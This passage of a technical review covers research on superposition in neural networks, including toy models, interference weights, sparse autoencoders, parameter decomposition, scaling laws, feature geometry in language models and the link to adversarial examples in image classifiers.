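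| First only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first two groups, subtracting the other two and multiplying by 4 gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The third input adds noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons in each group. Newgas also changed the loss, giving equal total weight to cases with neither, one or both inputs on. Otherwise the network could have scored well by fitting mainly the zeros, which are far more common.

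Gibson's *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* (2026) describes a network that has to report which inputs are active, whatever their size. The network learned a code much like the one Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found. Gibson compares this code to a Bloom filter, a data structure that records each item by switching on several shared bits, but doesn't fully explain the trained network either.

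### Interference weights

Sharing also complicates the connections between features. A researcher who knows the feature directions in two layers can calculate how strongly each feature in the first affects each feature in the second. Some of these connections are useful. Others exist only because features share dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note whose claims they ask readers to treat with low confidence.

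Their first example is the 2022 storage model with 100 features, 20 dimensions and p = 0.02. They treat it as a very simple circuit in which each feature should connect only to itself. The product WᵀW contains all 10,000 connections from input features to output features. The task requires only the 100 on the diagonal, and the other 9,900 are interference.

In this case, the task shows which connections are real. For more complicated networks, Olah and colleagues suggest two ways to define which are real. One is to compare each weight with its ideal value in a larger network where features don't have to share dimensions. The other is to remove one connection at a time and measure how the loss changes. Removing a real connection should raise the loss, whereas removing interference should leave it about the same or lower it.

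Training a second network from a different random seed can also help distinguish real connections from interference. When Olah and colleagues plotted one network's weights against the other's, the real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights were unrelated. Anthropic researchers had found a similar pattern in 2023 when comparing two one-layer language models. The distribution of weights was also similar, with most connections from a feature to possible next words near zero and a smaller group of large ones. Olah and colleagues stopped training the toy model early because this made it match the language models better. With longer training, the interference became more structured. Agreement between seeds could also be misleading when features are correlated.

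Size alone doesn't separate the two kinds of connection in real models. The language model had a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, and its plausible connections overlapped in size with the apparently spurious ones. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues trained a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions on a task where features affect one another. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, but the researchers couldn't find a setup where the overlap survived full training.

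Olah and colleagues used the toy model to test quick ways of finding the real connections, such as keeping the largest weights or those with the largest average effect on the output. These methods did better when the score gave more credit for connections that matter more to the loss. Checking every connection directly isn't practical in a large model, because ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Interference weights affect the output, so ignoring them could be unsafe. The researchers think these weights probably matter less than real connections for judging whether a model is aligned, but say they aren't fully convinced.

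### Sparse autoencoders on invented data

Researchers can also use toy models, whose features are known, to test methods for finding unknown features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. Ideally, each learned direction matches one feature.

In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested this idea in Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built activations directly from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, without using a toy network. About five features were active at a time. Some were active more often than others, and some tended to occur together. They trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the activations, with a penalty on the total strength of the directions it used.

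The autoencoder recovered nearly all the true directions over almost a tenfold range of penalties, even when the dictionary was several times larger than necessary. With too small a penalty, it reconstructed the data well without finding the true features, so good reconstruction is not enough to show that a dictionary is correct. Other signs, such as how closely dictionaries of different sizes agree, worked on the invented data and don't require knowing the true features.

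When they applied the same tests to a language model with 31 million parameters, the results looked too different from those on the invented data to interpret. The dictionaries might have been too small or undertrained, or the invented data too simple. Sharkey later called the language-model results "underwhelming" and strongly suspected that the dictionaries were undertrained. He also regretted publishing a tentative estimate of more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, because readers had taken it too seriously.

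Newer autoencoders often control the average number of active directions, known as L0, instead of using that penalty. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that setting L0 too low gives the wrong features, although researchers commonly treat L0 as a free choice, with lower values giving simpler descriptions and slightly worse reconstruction.

The first experiment used five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, so there was no superposition. On average two features were active, and the first tended to occur with each of the others. With L0 = 2, the autoencoder found all five. With L0 = 1.8, training moved the autoencoder away from the correct answer even when it started there. Its directions for the other four features each came to include some of the first feature's direction. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, they included a negative amount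 of it.

An autoencoder that can't use enough directions to describe every active feature reduces its error by combining features that often occur together into one direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a larger test with 50 features, about 11 of which were active at once. When they limited the autoencoder to five active directions at a time, the trained version had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers commonly compare dictionaries by reconstruction error at equal sparsity, which in this case would lead them to reject the correct one.

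Setting L0 too high also mixes features, but some of the dictionary's directions remain correct. Starting too high and lowering L0 during training recovered the true features, while starting too low left lasting errors. In the toy data, the dictionary's directions overlapped least at the correct L0, and researchers can measure this overlap even when the true features are unknown.

### Splitting the weights into parts

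Braun and colleagues built their compressed-computation network to test attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights, whereas sparse autoencoders analyze its activations. The method is meant to find components that add up to the original weights, with each component as simple as possible and only a few necessary for any given input.

In the 2022 storage model, the expected answer is one component per feature, containing that feature's column of W and zeros elsewhere. Standard matrix methods can't find this answer because they produce at most m components, fewer than the number of features. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the learned components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 is a perfect match), but were about 6% too short. The smaller case of five features in two dimensions also worked, but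 only after a special adjustment, probably because interference is so strong there.

The method also found components for the 100 functions in the compressed-computation network, although some included part of a second function. Work by Bhagat and colleagues has made this result harder to judge. The expected answer was one ReLU calculation per component, but the neurons had also learned to supply the unintended mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their new network for these tests because they understand its solution much better.

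Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, list several problems with the first method. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the user has to guess in advance how many components an input needs. Their replacement uses much smaller pieces and learns to predict which ones an input needs. It checks the prediction by weakening the other pieces by random amounts and seeing whether the output stays the same. The new method recovered the expected components in the same toy models without making them too short, and it also worked on harder versions where the first method struggled. Bushnaq and colleagues relied on already knowing the toy models' mechanisms to group the small pieces into full components, so they would still need a way to find those groups in a network whose mechanisms are unknown.

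## Whether the results hold for large language models

Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition and the mix of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons would probably carry over to real networks. They were much less certain about the geometric arrangements and the jumps during training.

"Toy Models of Superposition" cites four observations about neurons as evidence that superposition occurs in real networks. Polysemantic neurons exist in many real networks, and they often sit in the same layer as neurons that are easy to interpret, as in the toy models with a ReLU in the hidden layer. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth. Later layers detect more complex features, such as floppy ears instead of edges, which appear in fewer images, and the toy model predicts that rarer features share neurons more. Neurons in the first layers of language models are also often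 extremely polysemantic. Those layers may partly serve to separate the meanings of a single token, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and the feature for each meaning would be very rare.

The observations about depth and early layers are more informative because they connect polysemantic neurons to feature rarity. But Elhage and colleagues had no measurements of that rarity, and they listed estimating it as an open question.

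All four observations also concern polysemantic neurons, which can arise without superposition, either from a rotation of the feature directions or by chance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with at least as many neurons as features, where no feature had to share a neuron. Random starting weights sometimes gave several features a head start on the same neuron, and noise or a penalty favouring sparse activity then kept those features on it. Lecomte and colleagues saw this in both trained and simplified models. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained network.

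### Many features in few dimensions

In a language model's output layer, some directions must overlap because there are more tokens than dimensions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) points out that Llama 3 8B calculates scores for more than 128,000 tokens from a layer with 4,096 dimensions, so the directions for those scores can't all be perpendicular. This argument applies only to the output layer, where the designers fixed the number of tokens. It can't be extended to the middle of the network because nobody knows how many features there are.

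Sparse autoencoders provide the best-known evidence for the middle layers. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million directions. Many of the directions they examined were easy to interpret. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Strengthening or weakening a direction often changed the model's output in the way its interpretation suggested.

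About 65% of the 34 million directions were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million. Anthropic hasn't published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, but language models typically have at most several thousand dimensions in such a layer. The model therefore appears to have far more features than dimensions.

However, Templeton and colleagues chose the number of directions, so a dictionary with 34 million entries will contain more directions than dimensions whether or not the network uses them all. They present the method as the natural approach for someone who already believes the superposition hypothesis. The three autoencoders also reconstructed the activations imperfectly, explaining at least 65% of their variance. Templeton and colleagues say they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully describe the model's computation.

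Interpretable directions are also easier to find than one might expect. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which some autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The experiments that change a direction and observe the output are better evidence that the direction matters, but they test one direction at a time and don't show how many there are.

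A more direct test is to examine how neurons combine. In a 2023 study of the Pythia language models, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons in early layers that responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. For one compound word, adding the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other token combinations. This looks much like a shared code in a toy model. But Gurnee and colleagues didn't try to show that there were more features than neurons, and the compound word might itself be a combination of finer features.

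In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". They add that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. To settle the question, researchers would have to show that they can recover more features than the layer has dimensions, and that these features belong to the network rather than to the dictionary the autoencoder learns.

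### Loss and width

As language models get larger, their loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition helps explain the curve's shape. This is a stricter test of the toy model than finding polysemantic neurons, because the toy model makes a numerical prediction.

They used the 2022 network with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. In many runs, the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, so frequency fell faster when α was larger. They controlled superposition through weight decay, a training term that shrinks weights. With ordinary weight decay, the network stored mainly the most common features. When they reversed the term so that it pushed every feature direction towards length 1, the network stored all the features.

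In the first case, which they call weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network leaves out. If it stores only the m most common ones, the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest. For α above 1 this gives

L ∝ Σᵢ>ₘ 1/i^α ∝ 1/m^(α−1).

In the second case, strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. When n directions of length 1 share m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

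√((n − m) / (m(n − 1))),

which is close to 1/√m when n is much larger than m. Interference enters the loss as a square, so the loss falls as 1/m, as it did above the critical width in the MIT study of 10,000 equally common features. Liu and colleagues found that this relation holds for a wide range of frequencies, but not for very steep ones. When α is above about 1.5, the loss falls faster, roughly as 1/m^(2(α−1)).

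Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open-weight language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the output layer as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between these rows fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1. At that α, the loss should fall very slowly with width under weak superposition, and with an exponent of 1 under strong superposition. After allowing for a part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, they fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They also inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for the Chinchilla models.

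The fitted exponent is slightly below 1, by about twice its stated uncertainty, but much closer to the strong-superposition prediction than to the weak one. It is less clear that interference causes this scaling. Shi and colleagues reply in their September 2026 survey that the measurements concern only the output layer and do not identify what drives the loss throughout the network. The analysis also treats tokens as the features, whereas a language model presumably represents more abstract things too.

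Liu and colleagues acknowledge that wider language models are usually deeper too, and that extra layers should also reduce the loss by processing the text better. They suggest that the contributions of width and depth are similar in size, because designers balance them, but they don't know how the loss depends on depth. They also mention other theories in which loss falls as 1/m for reasons unrelated to superposition, although those apply mainly to networks with more capacity than the task needs. A stronger test would change the amount of interference in a language model while keeping its size fixed, and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

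### Geometry in real text

The features in the 2022 toy model form polygons and polyhedra, which keep interference small or make it negative, as one would expect when interference is mostly harmful. Researchers have found other shapes in language models, where related features tend to form clusters and the months of the year lie in order around a circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, a paper by researchers at Imperial College London, attributes this difference to the data.

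The 2022 network was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has 10,000 entries, one for each of the most frequent words, excluding common function words. An entry is 1 if the word appears and 0 otherwise, so the features occur together as words do in real text.

When features occur together, interference can be useful. Suppose two features always have the same value a, and a network with one dimension and no ReLU stores them as W = [1/√2, 1/√2]. Each output is then

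½a + ½a = a.

Half of each output is interference from the other feature, yet the reconstruction is perfect. The correlated features in the 2022 experiments couldn't benefit fully from interference because their values varied independently.

The same reasoning extends to larger groups. If the data vary in only m directions, a linear network of width m can reconstruct them exactly. The interference in feature i's readout is then (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, the part of xᵢ that its own direction does not supply. Real text meets this condition only approximately, so the network combines helpful interference with a ReLU and negative biases, which remove false signals when the context suggests a word that isn't there.

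The months form a circle because some appear together more often than others. January occurs more often alongside December and February than alongside August, and principal component analysis of the raw word data already gives a circle. The trained network's feature directions reproduce this circle. "Christmas" points roughly the same way as "December", so a mention of December helps to reconstruct "Christmas". A passage that lists all twelve months doesn't produce a false "Christmas", because the months' contributions nearly cancel.

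A network can depend heavily on context. Given only the word "Beatles", for example, the network reconstructs almost nothing. The surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81% of the held-out passages that contain the word.

The opposite pairs seen in the 2022 paper return when the network has more dimensions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used 12 features correlated in a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, like a linear network. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in six opposite pairs, which need at least one dimension each. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension.

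On the Wikipedia data, clusters of related words were clear at a width of 200 and weaker at 800, but adding weight decay brought them back at 800. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and storing n features separately in m dimensions requires directions whose squared lengths add up to about n, while the solution that exploits correlations needs a total of only m. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, so this could help explain the clusters in those models.

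A similar shape can have a different cause, however. A network trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) also arranges numbers in a circle, although no two numbers in its training data are correlated. It does so because it uses their sines and cosines to calculate the answer. Accuracy was 94% when the researchers kept only the directions for these values, and fell to 3% when they removed only those directions. A circle in a language model could have either origin. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Engels and colleagues in which changing the circular representations of days and months altered a language model's answers on two tasks. These experiments show that the model used the circles, but not whether each circle is a single feature or a set of correlated ones.

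Elhage and colleagues were therefore right to doubt that the geometry would hold in large language models. The regular shapes depend on features being nearly independent, and words do not occur independently of one another. The newer account explains more of what researchers see in language models, but it still comes from a one-layer network that ignores word order, and there is no complete mathematical theory of when each arrangement arises.

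### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues noticed that superposition provides a way to build one. Without superposition, the weights from all the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so an attacker can change that output only by changing the first feature. With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so the attacker can make many small changes whose effects add up.

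An attacker can choose combinations of features that rarely occur in normal data. If 100 features of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the squared weights for each output add up to 5 instead of 1. An attack of a given size can then move the output's pre-ReLU value √5 ≈ 2.2 times as far.

In the 2022 experiment, the adversarial attacks were a tenth as large as a typical input. The model's vulnerability to them more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of this applies to real networks, because adversarial examples already had good explanations that don't involve superposition.

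Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further, suggesting that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They first tested the connection in both directions in toy models. Making features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability to attack, although vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training, which uses a mixture of normal and attacked inputs, reduced both superposition and vulnerability.

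For a real network, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18, an image classifier. They couldn't measure its superposition directly, so they compared how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed its activations. At the same sparsity, the autoencoders better reconstructed activations from adversarially trained versions. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. Shi and colleagues are less convinced, because nobody has tested what else might make the activations easier to reconstruct.

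A different measure gave a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate each autoencoder feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and define an effective number of features

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

F is 50 if 50 features have equal shares, and close to 1 if one feature accounts for nearly everything. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In several image classifiers, including a ResNet-18, adversarial training sometimes increased F while making the network more robust. This happened on simple tasks when the network had spare capacity. F fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks.

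Bereska and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the simple claim that superposition causes vulnerability. However, their measure counts features rather than the overlap between them, so a network with spare neurons could add features without much extra interference. Both studies depend on sparse autoencoders to provide a proxy for something researchers can't observe, and neither proxy is clearly better.

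Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the final layer of a classifier, where the weights give the direction for each class. Suppose a linear layer E maps the input to m dimensions, and the network reads the score for each class along a direction w. The most efficient small change for turning class s into class t is then proportional to

Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ).

If the class directions overlap, this change also involves evidence for unrelated classes. In toy classifiers, attacks found by a standard search closely matched the formula's predictions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the width equalled the number of classes, the directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

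The toy classifiers also suggest why an attack on one network often works on another. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. The arrangements were nearly identical when the inputs were strongly correlated, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The researchers then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. One attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. With ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on other classes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Shi and colleagues report that the networks' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly constant across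 these widths. Something other than superposition in the narrow layer must therefore make the wider networks vulnerable. This could include superposition in earlier layers, which the study didn't measure.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but have not shown that it is necessary. The real networks tested were all image classifiers, so the evidence for language models is still indirect.

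### The dispute over method

Elhage and colleagues defend toy models as "useful proxies" for the superposition they suspect in real networks. Researchers can use a toy model to turn that suspicion into a specific prediction, such as an exponent for the loss or an effect of adversarial training. Gorton and Lewis argue that such a hypothesis "should gain credit for predicting a surprising phenomenon", even if someone later proposes another explanation.

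Critics, on the other hand, worry that results may depend on what the researchers simplified. Shi and colleagues write that a toy-model derivation of the scaling law "does not become a theorem about the trained network". Elhage and colleagues share some of this concern. They call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" and ask whether computing absolute values is representative or a peculiar case. The work on Wikipedia text supports the critics on geometry, since replacing independent features with real words changed the shapes. But the researchers discovered this with another toy model, in which they could vary the correlations and the width separately.

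Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition than ordinary networks. An ordinary network runs every neuron on every input, so giving a rare feature its own neuron wastes computation. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks at a time. If a network could run only the neurons each input needed, it could replace a polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones, avoiding interference without using more computation. DeepSeek-V3 and other large language models now use a mixture-of-experts design, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of the prediction.
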